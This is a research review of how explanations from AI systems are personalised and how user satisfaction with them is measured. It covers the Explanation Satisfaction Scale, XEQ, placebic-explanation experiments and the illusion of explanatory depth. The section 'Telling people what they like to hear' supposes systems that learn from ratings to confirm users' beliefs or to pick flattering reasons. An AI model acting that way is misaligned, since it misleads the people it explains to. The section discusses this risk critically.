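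The analysis covered 20 students who used the new version and 16 who used the original. Fourteen of the 20 went beyond the first page, compared with three of the 16. On average, students with the new version looked at the explanations for 34 seconds per hint, and the others for 7 seconds. Students with the new version also learned more and felt that they understood the hints better. This is some of the best evidence for tailoring explanations to individual traits, although the groups were small.

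Every student in the experiment had low scores on both traits, so the experiment doesn't show whether tailoring works better than giving everyone the more insistent version. The earlier finding that conscientious students learned less with explanations suggests that it would. Other experiments that Bahel and colleagues summarise also support tailoring. In one, Hostetter and colleagues improved students' learning by giving different reasons for a program's suggestions to those who wanted to learn and those who wanted to finish quickly.

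These successes all come from education, where students use a program for hours, long enough for it to observe them and to justify the time a questionnaire takes. Nimmo and colleagues point out that few AI systems that give explanations to lay users are meant for repeated use. For example, a bank may write to a refused applicant only once, and the applicant would probably spend longer on a personality test than on reading the letter.

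### A driving assistant that adapts as people use it

A system that people use repeatedly could learn from their reactions instead of a questionnaire. Silva, Schrum and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Towards Balancing Preference and Performance through Adaptive Personalized Explainability*, using a simulated city where participants directed a self-driving car to a destination. At each junction, an assistant suggested a turn and explained it, but about 30 per cent of its suggestions were wrong. Participants learned beforehand to recognise and ignore bad suggestions, such as any whose explanation mentioned the weather.

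The researchers first compared three explanation formats with 30 people: a sentence, a picture of the road with important areas highlighted (a feature map), and a decision tree with the relevant path marked. Participants preferred sentences to feature maps and feature maps to decision trees. They also accepted wrong advice less often with sentences than with feature maps.

Decision trees took the longest to read, but after a mistake, participants were less likely to make another one immediately with trees than with either of the other formats. Silva and colleagues think the trees made it easier to see what had gone wrong.

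Participants did not perform best with the format they favoured. For example, people who liked feature maps were not especially good at using them. Since most of the 30 participants favoured sentences, the groups that preferred other formats must have been small, so a modest link between preference and performance could have gone undetected. But the result gives designers no reason to assume that the format users prefer is also the most useful one.

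Silva and colleagues therefore built a system that tracks both. It keeps one set of probabilities for choosing a format, d_P, based on whether the person wanted to see each format again, and another, d_T, based on how often they took a wrong turn with it. At each junction it combines them:

d_B = λ × d_P + (1 − λ) × d_T

The weight λ is the probability, predicted by a neural network, that the person will turn the correct way. Preference counts most when λ is 0.8, and performance counts most when it is 0.2.

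To see the effect, take an invented driver who likes sentences but makes the fewest mistakes with decision trees:

| Format | Preference (d_P) | Performance (d_T) | Chance when the right turn is likely | Chance when a mistake is likely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.52 | 0.28 |
| Feature map | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.28 | 0.22 |
| Decision tree | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.20 | 0.50 |

The driver mostly gets sentences on easy stretches and decision trees when a mistake seems likely.

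Another 60 people tried this balanced system and one of four alternatives, so each comparison involved only some of them. People accepted wrong advice less often with the balanced system than with one that picked formats at random, and they felt it suited their preferences better. With a system that considered only their preferences, they accepted more wrong advice and took longer routes than with the balanced one. Yet they rated the preference-only system higher while driving, when the program asked after each junction whether they wanted to see that kind of explanation again.

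The balanced system did not do significantly better than one that considered only performance, or than one that gave everybody sentences, so the experiment found no gain from personalising over giving everyone a good explanation. Silva and colleagues see the comparison with sentences as encouraging, because a designer could use the balanced system without first running a study to find the best format. Their argument is reasonable, but a comparison this small could have missed a real disadvantage of the balanced system.

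The method would be hard to use outside a simulation. To count and predict mistakes, the system needed the correct turn at every junction, even where it had recommended the wrong one. An assistant with that information could simply give the right advice. Silva and colleagues acknowledge that this information may be hard to get in practice, and suggest outside sources such as GPS for checking directions. A bank writing a letter to an applicant has no equivalent source for checking whether the applicant is about to misunderstand it.

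### Telling people what they like to hear

Without a measure of mistakes, a system that adapts to its users will have to rely on their ratings, as the preference-only driving assistant did. This is riskier when the system can adapt the content of its explanations as well as their format. Miller and colleagues cite research in which people did not judge explanations mainly by how likely the cited cause was to be true. They also considered usefulness and relevance, and they preferred causes that fitted what they already believed. A system that learned from ratings might therefore learn to confirm its users' beliefs. In the study of fake product reviews described in the previous section, the researchers designed explanations to fit readers' beliefs from the start, by telling ChatGPT to reason from the clues that readers already trusted.

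A tailored letter can also mislead even when everything in it is true, like the letter that mentioned only debt. If the invented bank's system learned that an applicant disliked hearing about debt, it might mention only income, and the applicant might rate the letter highly.

The bank's own interests could make this worse. If it judged its letters by how few people complained, it could test which true reason each kind of applicant was most likely to accept, and then give that one. Two people with the same income, debt and time in the job might then get different reasons. An auditor comparing their letters would have trouble telling whether the bank had treated the applicants differently or only changed the wording to suit them.

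This risk doesn't apply equally to all tailoring. An applicant who asks how much debt to pay off has chosen the topic, and the bank can check its answer against the scoring rule. The bank can also define a term for a first-time borrower without leaving out a reason. The fixed record used by Musicco and colleagues is a sensible starting point because an auditor could compare every version with it. But their patient texts lost information about direction even with such a record and an automatic check, so the bank would also need to require certain content in every version, such as all the main reasons and whether each counted for or against the applicant. It could then adapt the order, vocabulary and amount of background to the reader.

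## How is satisfaction with an explanation measured?

A bank would need a questionnaire to find out whether applicants like its letters. Researchers in explainable AI often use the Explanation Satisfaction Scale, which Hoffman and colleagues published in 2018. Blom and colleagues used five of its statements to compare shorter and longer explanations. The meaning of these ratings depends on what the statements cover and how well researchers have tested them.

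### The eight statements

Hoffman and colleagues define explanation satisfaction as the degree to which users feel that they understand the system being explained. Because this is a feeling, someone who misunderstands the system can still be fully satisfied. Users fill in a satisfaction scale after they have worked with the system and received at least one explanation. They rate each statement from 1 ("I disagree strongly") to 5 ("I agree strongly"), with 3 as neutral.

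Suppose that the invented bank has sent its applicant the letter "Your debt was too high for someone with your income and time in the job." The applicant might answer like this:

| Subject of the statement | Answer |
|---|---|
| I understand how the system works | 4 |
| The explanation is satisfying | 4 |
| It has sufficient detail | 3 |
| It seems complete | 4 |
| It tells me how to use the system | 3 |
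| It is useful to my goals | 5 |
| It shows me how accurate the system is | 2 |
| It lets me judge when to trust the system and when not to | 3 |
| Total | 28 out of 40 |

The applicant's answers average 3.5. They gave a 5 because they now know what to work on. They are neutral about how to use the system because applicants don't operate it, and the letter contains nothing about how often the system is right. Hoffman and colleagues report totals, while other researchers average the answers or report each statement separately.

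None of the eight statements is about whether the explanation is true. The one about accuracy refers to the system's accuracy. If the system had really refused the applicant because of their postcode, a letter giving debt as the reason could have earned the same 28 points.

The first statement is also awkward for a refusal letter, because it is about how the system works in general, while the letter explains only one decision. An applicant who reads carefully enough to notice this might answer 2 instead of 4, which would lower the letter's score.

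Researchers don't always use the same wording. The journal version of the report, *Measures for explainable AI* (2023), lists only seven statements and leaves out the one about trust. *Uncertainty Awareness and Trust in Explainable AI* (2025) includes a trust statement, but it is about whether the explanation shows how trustworthy the system is. The original trust statement is about knowing when to trust the system and when not to, so an explanation can score well on it by helping people recognise bad decisions. An explanation that only made the system look reliable could score well on the reworded statement. Scores from different versions are therefore only roughly comparable.

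### The checklist for researchers

Hoffman and colleagues also wrote a Goodness Checklist, with seven yes-or-no statements on nearly the same subjects. It is meant to let independent researchers judge an explanation in advance, without having used the system for a task of their own. The people who built the system should not fill it in. In the bank's case, an outside researcher could use the checklist on a draft of the letter before applicants received it, and applicants could rate the final letter with the scale.

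The two judgements may differ, since a researcher might consider "length of residence" a detailed enough reason for refusal when an applicant would not. But the checklist is less independent of users' feelings than its purpose suggests, because one of its statements is that the explanation "is satisfying". It also has no statement about whether the explanation is true, which a researcher, unlike an applicant, could check against the scoring rule.

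### What the 2018 validation found

The first test of the scale concerned content validity, which is whether a questionnaire covers the right subject matter. At a meeting sponsored by DARPA, the research agency of the US military, 35 practitioners looked at nine draft statements. They rated each as essential, useful but not essential, or not necessary for measuring satisfaction. Hoffman and colleagues turned the ratings into a content-validity ratio between −1 and +1:

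ratio = 2 × (share of ratings that were "essential" or "useful") − 1

The average ratio was 0.43 both for people with doctorates and for those who called themselves researchers, 0.57 for a group labelled "others" and 0.60 for computer scientists. Hoffman and colleagues cite a recommended minimum of 0.50, which two of the four groups did not reach, but still considered this reasonably high agreement given the number of raters.

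The test was also quite easy to pass. A ratio of 0.43 means about 72 per cent of ratings were favourable. Because two of the three possible answers count as favourable, people answering at random would reach 0.33. Lawshe, who devised the method in 1975, counted only "essential" as favourable.

The raters were mostly computer scientists, engineers and research managers. Only three identified as psychologists, and they gave especially high ratings to the statement about the user's goals. The raters could say what experts think satisfaction consists of, but Miller and colleagues would question whether such experts know what matters to lay users.

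One draft statement, that the explanation contained irrelevant details, confused many of the 35 people. It was the only statement where agreement counted against the explanation. Hoffman and colleagues dropped it, which left eight statements.

They then calculated Cronbach's alpha, a measure of whether people who give high ratings on one statement also tend to give high ratings on the others:

α = k/(k − 1) × (1 − Σ sᵢ² / s²)

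Here k is the number of statements, sᵢ² is the variance of the answers to statement i, and s² is the variance of people's total scores. Suppose each of the eight statements has a variance of 1. If the answers are unrelated, the variance of the totals is the sum of the eight variances, 8, and alpha is 0. If each person gives the same answer to all eight statements, the variance of the totals is 64, and alpha is 8/7 × (1 − 8/64) = 1.

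Alpha for the satisfaction scale was 0.86, and researchers usually accept anything above 0.7. But Hoffman and colleagues do not state whose answers they used to calculate it. They also report an average correlation of 0.71 between the statements. Eight statements that vary about equally and correlate that strongly would have an alpha of about 0.95, while an alpha of 0.86 corresponds to an average correlation of about 0.43. One of the two reported figures is probably a mistake.

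A high alpha doesn't show that a questionnaire measures satisfaction specifically. In Naveed and colleagues' study of fake product reviews, the satisfaction items also had an alpha of 0.86, but the satisfaction ratings were almost identical to those for ease of understanding. They compare this to the halo effect, in which a general good impression raises every rating. Eight statements that all reflect a general good impression would also have a high alpha.

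### Eight volunteers and two puzzling numbers

In the last test, Hoffman and colleagues checked whether the scale could distinguish good explanations from bad ones. They asked experts to write good explanations of how cruise control works, how computers predict hurricanes and how phones find directions. They wrote the bad versions themselves, leaving things out and adding irrelevant details and some errors. Eight students and junior researchers at their institute rated the explanations.

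The good explanations averaged 42.75 points and the bad ones 30.00. Hoffman and colleagues call the difference marginally significant, at p < .08, and the effect large. Two of the published numbers can't be right as they stand:

- The test statistic appears as F = .455, which would give a p value of about 0.5. An F of 4.55 would fit the reported p value, so the decimal point is probably in the wrong place.
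- An average of 42.75 is impossible with eight statements worth up to 5 points each, because the maximum is 40. Nine statements would allow 45, so the volunteers may have received the draft that still included irrelevant details, although the report indicates that they used the shortened scale.

*Measures for explainable AI*, the journal version, doesn't settle either question because it omits the ratios, the alpha and the volunteers' results. It does report that the researchers had evaluated their measures only in small, targeted studies, and it calls for more work on the measures' validity.

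Even with corrected numbers, the test would show little about ordinary explanations. The good text about phones is about 100 words long and the bad one is 40. The bad text about cruise control is nearly as long as the good one but uses the phrase "bidirectional screw-drive electric motor". The volunteers may have reacted to length, jargon, errors or all three. It would be more useful to have many lay users rate explanations that differ in one known respect, such as whether they are true.

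### Points for detail

The statements on sufficient detail and completeness favour longer explanations, and the discarded statement was the only one that specifically lowered the score for padding. Without it, someone who finds an explanation tedious can show this only in their rating of the general statement about whether the explanation is satisfying.

Suppose that the bank adds two paragraphs on the history of its lending policy. The applicant raises their answers on detail from 3 to 5 and on completeness from 4 to 5, but also notices that the new paragraphs have nothing to do with their case. The table shows the effect on the average score, with the answer on irrelevant details reversed so that 5 is best:

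| | Short letter | Padded letter |
|---|---|---|
| The eight remaining statements | 28 points | 31 points |
| No irrelevant details | 5 points | 1 point |
| Average of eight statements | 3.5 | 3.9 |
| Average of all nine | 3.7 | 3.6 |

The padding raises the letter's score on the published scale but slightly lowers it on the nine-statement draft. The effect may be smaller in real studies, since repetition did not significantly raise ratings in the experiment by Blom and colleagues.

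Another solution would be to ask a question whose best answer is in the middle of the scale. In *Predicting Satisfaction of Counterfactual Explanations from Human Ratings of Explanatory Qualities* (2025), participants rated the complexity of explanations from −2 for "too simple" to +2 for "too complex", with 0 as ideal. They were most satisfied with explanations rated close to 0, and low satisfaction was more common at both ends. Satisfaction also rose with completeness, so people seem to want explanations that are complete but not complicated. This kind of question would have let the applicant report that the padded letter was too complex.

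The statements about accuracy and use also favour some explanations over others. They suit an analyst who works with an AI system every day, but not a refused applicant, who never uses the system. The bank could raise its score by adding the system's error rate to every letter, which might be good practice but would not help the applicant understand the refusal.

### Scales for more than one explanation

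When someone can ask follow-up questions rather than just read a single letter, their satisfaction may depend on the whole exchange. The System Causability Scale, published by Holzinger and colleagues in 2020, covers part of this. Its ten statements, modelled on a popular software usability questionnaire, include one about whether explanations arrived in time. *Measures for explainable AI* argues that the scale mixes the quality of explanations with users' satisfaction, which Hoffman and colleagues tried to separate with their own checklist and scale.

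*XEQ Scale for Evaluating XAI Experience Quality* (Wijekoon, Wiratunga and colleagues, 2024) reports that the only validation of Holzinger's scale was one small medical study. In *Quality of explanation of xAI from the prespective of Italian end-users*, Attanasio and Mortezapour (2025) have since translated the scale into Italian, collected ratings of its content and interviewed users, who understood the questions fully. Users need to understand the questions, but their answers can still have little to do with the quality of an explanation.

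Wijekoon and colleagues developed the XEQ scale specifically for repeated interaction. It has 18 statements, which they assigned to four dimensions:

| Dimension | What it covers | Statements | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning | Gaining knowledge or competence | 4 | The experience helped me understand how reliable the system is |
| Utility | Help with completing a task | 6 | I could make better-informed decisions |
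| Fulfilment | Achieving what the user wanted from the explanations | 5 | All my questions received answers |
| Engagement | Quality of the interaction | 3 | The explanations arrived promptly |

Wijekoon and colleagues started with 40 statements, most of them from earlier scales, and cut them to 32 by removing overlaps. Thirteen experts then rated how relevant each one was. The final 18 include four that only ten of the 13 experts considered relevant, just under the usual threshold. One of the four is "The experience was satisfying". The final scale leaves out the statements about adjusting or requesting detail, a surprising gap for a scale meant for interactive explanations. A bank that offered more detail on request could not use the scale to find out directly whether applicants could get it.

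To test the scale, the researchers recruited 238 people to rate a chatbot that recommends university courses or a system that assesses welfare applications. Each person saw either a good version or a deliberately poor one. The poor versions gave less varied explanations, did not tailor them to what the user wanted or knew, and did little to encourage interaction. The good versions averaged 70.96 points out of 90 and the poor ones 57.97, a clearly significant difference. The scale's internal consistency (alpha) was 0.96.

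The difference between individual ratings was less clear. The researchers trained a simple program to predict from a person's 18 answers which version they had seen. It was right 63 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. Wijekoon and colleagues report an effect size of 1.76, but such a program should be right about 80 per cent of the time with an effect that large. Their t-test implies an effect size closer to 0.8, which fits the 63 per cent much better.

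The researchers asked 35 of the people who had rated the course chatbot to rate it again after four weeks. The two sets of scores correlated at 0.76, so opinions were fairly stable. There is less support for treating the four dimensions as separate, because one general factor dominated the answers, much like the halo effect in the study of fake reviews. A low score for utility may therefore partly reflect a poor overall impression.

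Participants also watched videos of the exchanges instead of taking part in them. Someone watching a stranger ask about a refused loan can judge whether the answers are clear, but not how it feels to be unable to get an answer to their own question.

*Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2022), by Silva and colleagues, introduced a third scale. The researchers combined questions into one survey and found three groups of answers that went together, which they interpreted as transparency, usability and simulatability (how easily a person can work out what the system will do). The alphas were between 0.81 and 0.83. Scores on the combined scale correlated with trust and with performance. The 2018 validation of the Explanation Satisfaction Scale lacks this kind of evidence. But Silva and colleagues found the groups only after collecting the data, and they left it to future work to check whether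 the scale is reliable and valid in other studies.

### The scale in a no-code tool

*Explaining AI Without Code* (Abarca, Carvallo and colleagues, 2026) used all eight statements with ten novices in machine learning and ten experts. Participants used DashAI, a program for training models without writing code, to produce three kinds of explanation, including SHAP values for a single prediction. At least 80 per cent succeeded at each task. Participants then rated the explanations in a session of about an hour.

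The median answer was 5 for usefulness and accuracy, and 4 for the other six statements. Novices tended to give higher ratings than experts, who were more critical of the amount of detail and completeness. The difference was not significant (p = 0.082), but with only ten people in each group, the study could easily have missed a real difference. The analysis also reduced each person's average to above or below the median, which discards much of the information in the ratings.

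Alpha was 0.74, lower than in the original report but still acceptable. This is some independent evidence that the statements belong together, though it comes from only 20 people.

The high rating for accuracy is odd, because none of the explanations was designed to show how often the model is right. One kind showed how predictions changed with an input, another ranked the inputs by how much the model's performance fell without them, and SHAP divided a single prediction among the inputs. But participants had looked at the models' results in earlier tasks, and may have credited the explanations with what they learned there.

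The novices also differed from refused applicants in that they had trained the model themselves and had just watched a video on how to read the explanations. Their ratings show that beginners can be content with such explanations after some instruction, which a bank's letter usually doesn't include.

### Positive ratings in MetaExplainer

Chari, Seneviratne and colleagues (2025), in *MetaExplainer*, used a shorter set of four statements, partly reworded. MetaExplainer uses language models to identify what kind of explanation a question calls for, runs a suitable method and writes up the result. The 20 participants were students and researchers who worked with AI, so they were not lay users. Each rated a random selection of explanations of diabetes predictions:

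| | Similar cases | Contrastive | Counterfactual | Data used | Reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I understand the system correctly | 3.00 | 3.79 | 3.62 | 4.08 | 3.48 |
| Sufficiently complete | 3.14 | 3.53 | 3.43 | 3.88 | 3.32 |
| Sufficient detail | 3.43 | 3.79 | 3.57 | 4.08 | 3.54 |
| Useful to my goals | 3.14 | 3.89 | 3.48 | 4.28 | 3.60 |
| "Positive" respondents | 93% | 90% | 91% | 93% | 95% |

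The last row looks much better than the others because Chari and colleagues counted neutral answers as positive. Explanations based on similar cases averaged 3.00 for understanding, which is the neutral point, but 93 per cent of respondents were still counted as positive. The percentages are also nearly the same for all five types of explanation, even though the averages differ by up to a point. Even the averages are hard to compare, because each type of explanation answered different questions about the predictions.

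Chari and colleagues report a lower figure of 67 per cent for the system as a whole. This is an average across nine statements, five of them about curiosity, such as "I want to know more about what the AI did". People may agree with that statement because the system interests them or because it hasn't explained enough. The average for the other four statements, about trust and liking, is 48 per cent. Only a third of participants gave a neutral or positive answer about whether they felt confident in the system.

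The written explanations also scored only 25 per cent on an automatic check of how faithful they were to the information behind them. Participants had little chance of noticing this, and their ratings couldn't reveal it because none of the four statements was about whether the explanation was true.

### What an average of 3.5 means

Suppose the invented bank surveys all its refused applicants and the average is 3.5. This is above the neutral point, but it doesn't show that applicants were satisfied. The average could come from a group who all answered 3 or 4, or from two equal groups, one answering 5 throughout and the other 2. In the second case, half the applicants found the letter unsatisfactory.

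Two applicants can also give the same total score for different reasons. The applicant who gave 28 points found the short letter very useful but not especially detailed. Another could give 5 for both detail and completeness, only 2 for usefulness, and the same answers otherwise, and also reach 28. The bank would have good reason to keep the letter as it is for the first applicant and rewrite it for the second, so it should look at the answers to each statement as well as the average.

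The neutral point is also a poor dividing line between good and bad explanations. In the XEQ study, good explanations averaged 3.9 per statement, but even those designed to be unhelpful averaged 3.2, above the neutral 3. The bad texts that Hoffman and colleagues wrote also scored above neutral, at 3.75 per statement if the volunteers rated eight statements or 3.3 if they rated nine. People may be polite, or may rate a text generously when they don't know what a better one would look like.

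A comparison group would make the 3.5 easier to interpret. If the bank had randomly sent half the applicants its old letter, an average rating of 3.4 for that letter would mean the new one was hardly an improvement, while 2.5 would mean applicants clearly preferred the new one. Neither Abarca and colleagues nor Chari and colleagues had a comparison group, so their ratings can't show how much the explanations added to what people already thought of the software.

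People given no explanation could not fill in the scale, because its statements refer to one. Researchers therefore have to compare different explanations, as *GANterfactual* does. In that study, people without medical training each rated one of three kinds of visual explanation for an AI system's decisions about chest X-rays, and also tried to predict the decisions. The bank could compare its explanation with a letter that contains only the refusal and a polite sentence about its lending criteria. If applicants were just as satisfied with that letter, the 3.5 would be very weak evidence that the explanation was good.

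With published norms, the bank could also check whether its score was unusually high or low. *Measures for explainable AI* sets no minimum acceptable score and argues that such thresholds depend on the use. Wijekoon and colleagues plan to collect XEQ ratings for more than 100 real systems and rank new ones against them, from "excellent" for the top tenth to "bad" for the lowest quarter. But if most companies send their customers poor explanations, a poor letter could still rank well.

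## Does a satisfied user understand the system?

The Explanation Satisfaction Scale measures only how satisfied users feel, so researchers also need to test understanding, for example by asking users to predict what the system will do. Including an explanation the researchers know to be useless helps. If users rate it as highly as a good one but do worse on the test, their ratings are a poor guide to what they understood.

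### Explanations without content

A placebic explanation looks like an explanation but gives no new information. The invented bank could write, "We refused your application because it did not meet our requirements for approval." The applicant already knew that from the refusal.

The idea comes from a field experiment reported in *The Mindlessness of Ostensibly Thoughtful Action* (Langer, Blank and Chanowitz, 1978), which studied 120 people who were about to use a photocopier at a New York university. An experimenter asked each person to let them go first, giving no reason, a real reason or an empty one. The favour was small if the experimenter had fewer pages to copy than the other person, and large if the experimenter had more.

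| Reason | Agreed to a small favour | Agreed to a large favour |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 24% |
| "because I have to make copies" | 93% | 24% |
| "because I'm in a rush" | 94% | 42% |

Having to make copies is an empty reason for using a copier, since it applies to everyone who uses one, yet for a small favour it worked as well as the real reason. Langer and colleagues suggest that people were agreeing out of habit to small requests that came with a reason, without considering the reason itself. When the favour was large, the empty reason had no effect, presumably because people had started to listen. Each version of the small favour was tested on only 15 or 16 people. *Mindlessness or mindfulness* (1984), a partial replication with 82 people, also found that compliance depended on which reason the experimenter gave, so people do listen at least some of the time.

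The experiment measured whether people complied, not whether they felt satisfied or understood anything. A refused loan is also more like the large favour than the small one, and an applicant will probably read the letter closely. But close reading only helps if the applicant can tell that something is missing from the letter.

Researchers have since tried empty explanations with AI systems, and *Beyond Satisfaction* summarises several of their studies. Eiband and colleagues found that empty explanations raised trust in a food recommendation system as much as real ones did. In a study by Liu, empty explanations raised trust when people thought a human had written them, but not when they thought a machine had. Nourani and colleagues used heatmaps that were supposed to show which part of a picture an image classifier had relied on, and found that meaningless heatmaps lowered people's opinion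 of the system. It is much easier to see that a heatmap has marked the wrong part of a picture than to tell whether a sentence about a credit score leaves out the real reason.

### The Social Security experiment

*Beyond Satisfaction*, by Shymanski, Brue and Sen, also reports an experiment that directly compared satisfaction with performance. The experiment was about Social Security, the American state pension. People can start drawing it at any age from 62 to 70, and waiting increases the monthly payment. The best age to start depends mainly on how long someone will live and, for couples, also on the size of both pensions.

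The researchers recruited 189 adults online and divided them into three groups of 63. In ten practice scenarios, participants saw details of a single person or a couple, including how long each would live, and chose the age at which each should start. Everyone then saw the best starting ages, which came from an online calculator. One group saw nothing else, while the other two also saw a message that the researchers had written and attributed to an "AI agent".

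For a person who should wait until 70, the placebic message was that filing at 70 "produces the most benefits in the long run". The informative message, which the researchers call "actionable", added that the person would live a long time and so should wait for the higher monthly payments. A participant could apply that reason to other people.

The test had ten new scenarios, with 18 ages to choose and no messages. Participants earned a bonus for each choice, and the bonus shrank by a quarter for every year of error. Because the AI always recommended the best age, solving a scenario was the same as predicting the AI's recommendation.

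| Average error per choice, in years | No explanation | Placebic | Informative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice | 3.23 | 3.36 | 2.95 |
| Test | 2.87 | 3.05 | 2.52 |

The informative group made significantly smaller errors in the test than the placebic group (p = .0025). Its advantage over the group without explanations was not quite significant (p = .073), although it earned significantly larger bonuses than both other groups. Errors and bonuses can differ in this way because an error of four years already reduced the bonus to zero, so larger errors could not reduce it further. All three groups improved after practice, probably because they learned something from seeing the right ages, even without a reason. But the informative group's average error was still two and a half years, out of a possible eight.

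### How to show that two ratings are the same

After the test, participants rated the agent on a seven-point scale. The informative and placebic groups were almost equally satisfied with it, and the difference was not significant (p = .843). This is only weak evidence that the groups were equally satisfied, because a study can easily miss a real difference. The researchers therefore ran an equivalence test, which assumes that the groups differ by a meaningful amount and checks whether the data rule this out.

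They first had to decide how large a difference would matter, and chose half a point. They then carried out two tests, one against the possibility that informative messages were at least half a point more satisfying, and one against the possibility that they were at least half a point less so:

t₁ = (0.5 − d) / SE and t₂ = (0.5 + d) / SE

Here d is the difference between the two averages, and SE is its standard error, which measures how much d would vary by chance if the researchers repeated the study. With groups of this size, t₁ and t₂ must both exceed about 1.66. The published statistics imply that d was about 0.053 points in favour of the informative messages and SE about 0.266, so t₁ = 0.447 ÷ 0.266 = 1.68 and t₂ = 0.553 ÷ 0.266 = 2.08. Both exceed the threshold, so the researchers can conclude that any true difference is probably smaller than half a point.

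The result only just reaches significance (p = .048). The test would have failed with a margin of 0.45 points instead of 0.5. Some researchers might also consider a difference of 0.4 points worth knowing about.

The satisfaction measure is a bigger limitation. "Satisfaction with the agent" was the average of three statements, only one of which concerned the explanations. The other two were about enjoying the agent and the collaboration with it. The equivalence therefore shows mainly that participants found both kinds of message equally pleasant. Participants also rated three statements about whether the explanations had given them useful insights. Those ratings were higher for the informative messages, but the tests established neither a significant difference (p = .091) nor equivalence (p = .416). Participants may have noticed part of the difference in quality.

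The placebic messages also failed to work as a placebo in the usual sense of making people feel better than they would with nothing. All three groups rated their satisfaction with the practice section, and the placebic group was not significantly more satisfied than the group that received no messages.

### The same comparison with chess

The team had already found a similar pattern with chess puzzles, which Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025) describe in *Not All Explanations are Created Equal*. The puzzles involved forks, where one piece attacks two others at once, and pins, where a piece can't move without exposing a more valuable one behind it. When participants chose a wrong move during practice, the program recommended the right one. The placebic message was "This move is the most advantageous", while the informative one named the tactic, as in "forks the king and rook with your pawn".

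Participants then solved up to five puzzles without help. The score for each puzzle was

score = 1 / √(moves × seconds)

so that mistakes and slowness both lowered it. The average was 0.129 with informative messages, 0.102 with placebic ones and 0.110 with none. Every puzzle needed two correct moves, and making them in 30 seconds scores 0.129, while taking 48 seconds scores 0.102. The informative group did significantly better than the placebic group (p = .024) but, as with Social Security, not clearly better than the group without explanations.

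During practice, the placebic group scored highest, at 0.130. Its average fell by 21 per cent once the help stopped, while the informative group's rose slightly. Someone who saw only the practice scores would have concluded that the empty messages were working.

Shymanski and colleagues found no significant differences in satisfaction. But each group had only about 30 people, and they ran no equivalence test, so the ratings could have differed somewhat. The performance results are also weakened because the researchers discarded 163 of the 371 test attempts, including all those that participants had not finished or that contained more than ten mistakes. They wanted to remove people who were guessing, but someone who fails a puzzle may not have understood forks, which is what the test was meant to detect.

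### Preferred explanations and better decisions

Doubts about ratings are older than these two experiments. In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020), Buçinca, Lin and colleagues asked people to judge from photographs whether the fat content of a meal was above a certain percentage. A simulated AI gave an answer, which was right three quarters of the time, and explained it with either photographs of four similar meals or a list of the main ingredients it had recognised. Sixty-five people saw each kind of explanation for half of the session.

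Most participants preferred the AI that listed ingredients to the one that showed similar meals (63 per cent), trusted it more (65 per cent) and found it more helpful (68 per cent). When the AI was right, they did about equally well with both. When it was wrong, they answered correctly 63 per cent of the time with the similar meals, but only 48 per cent of the time with the ingredient lists most of them preferred, about the same as guessing.

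The researchers also showed 183 other people the same photographs, told them the true fat content and asked them only to predict the AI's answer. These participants predicted equally well with both kinds of explanation and mostly preferred the ones that used similar meals. The researchers could not have learned from these scores, or from the other group's preferences, which explanation protected people better against wrong advice.

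Buçinca and colleagues attribute the difference to effort. People have to study the explanation to predict the AI's answer, but when judging a meal they can ignore it and accept the answer. Participants in the prediction task said the ingredient lists required more thought. In real decisions, people may have skipped the lists but been impressed that the AI had named the ingredients. The researchers repeated both experiments with nearly the same set-up and got the same main results.

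This is a problem for prediction tests as well as for ratings, but it is a smaller one when the participants are applicants a bank has refused, because they do need to predict how the bank will treat their next application. To find out whether an explanation protects people from wrong advice, a researcher has to include wrong advice in the test.

Users can also give higher ratings to explanations that deceive them. Buçinca and colleagues cite an experiment by Lakkaraju and Bastani in which participants were almost ten times as likely to trust a biased model when they saw a misleading explanation as when they saw a truthful one that revealed the bias.

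### The illusion of explanatory depth

He and colleagues suspected that users of their GPT-4 chat had an illusion of explanatory depth, a term from a 2002 study by the psychologists Rozenblit and Keil. In that study, people rated their understanding of devices and natural phenomena, and consistently lowered their ratings after writing an explanation or answering questions about them. The effect is stronger for how things work than for facts, perhaps because people know at once whether they can name a capital city but have little practice explaining how a bicycle works.

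Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021), in *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, looked for the same illusion in people who used SHAP attributions. Participants played private lenders and saw a table of 16 loan requests, with the AI's estimate of the risk that each borrower would miss a payment. Colours showed how far each input had raised or lowered that estimate. Participants explored the table, wrote down how they thought the AI worked, took an eight-question test and then saw their results.

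At each stage, they rated their understanding from 1 to 7. Forty people took part in video calls with a researcher, and 107 did the study online by themselves:

| Average rating after | With a researcher | Alone |
|---|---|---|
| Seeing the predictions without explanations | – | 4.33 |
| Exploring the SHAP attributions | 4.60 | 4.75 |
| Writing an explanation | 3.95 | 4.61 |
| Taking the test | 4.10 | 4.63 |
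| Seeing the test results | 3.73 | 3.64 |

In both groups, participants lowered their ratings of their own understanding after learning how badly they had done on the test, not after taking it. On average, they answered fewer than three of the eight questions correctly, while guessing would have given 1.86. Those who took part with a researcher had already become less confident after writing their explanations. They had also spent far longer on the task, so they may have been more honest with themselves about gaps in their understanding. Those who worked alone ended up rating their understanding lower than they had before seeing any explanation.

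Participants unsurprisingly revised their ratings after learning that they had got five or six questions wrong. The test also demanded more than they had claimed to know. A rating of 4 meant that they thought they knew which inputs mattered more than others, but six of the questions required them to predict the risk to within a range of about 20 percentage points, so someone could know that credit history matters most and still fail. Even so, Chromik and colleagues show that ratings given straight after reading an explanation are unstable, and that is when most satisfaction questionnaires are given.

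The illusion may also persist despite some correction. *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2019), a literature review, describes "knowledge shields", arguments that learners use to protect an oversimplified understanding from evidence against it. An applicant who believes that only debt counts might explain away a neighbour's refusal by assuming that the neighbour had a hidden debt. *Principles of Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2021) warns that more explanatory material may make a system seem more trustworthy without improving people's understanding or performance.

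People can also understand a system better without feeling that they do. Rong and colleagues cite research in which explanations that showed a model's inner workings improved people's tested understanding but did not significantly change how well they felt they understood.

### When ratings track understanding

A recent experiment suggests a condition under which ratings are informative. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) showed 200 people line charts that a simulated AI had sorted into two classes. Ordinary knowledge did not help people with these charts. A highlighted region was supposed to mark the part of the line that had determined the AI's decision. The researchers had generated both the charts and the decisions, so they knew the correct region and could misplace the highlighting by an exact amount. Depending on the group, the highlighting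 overlapped with the correct region by 100, 85, 70 or 55 per cent.

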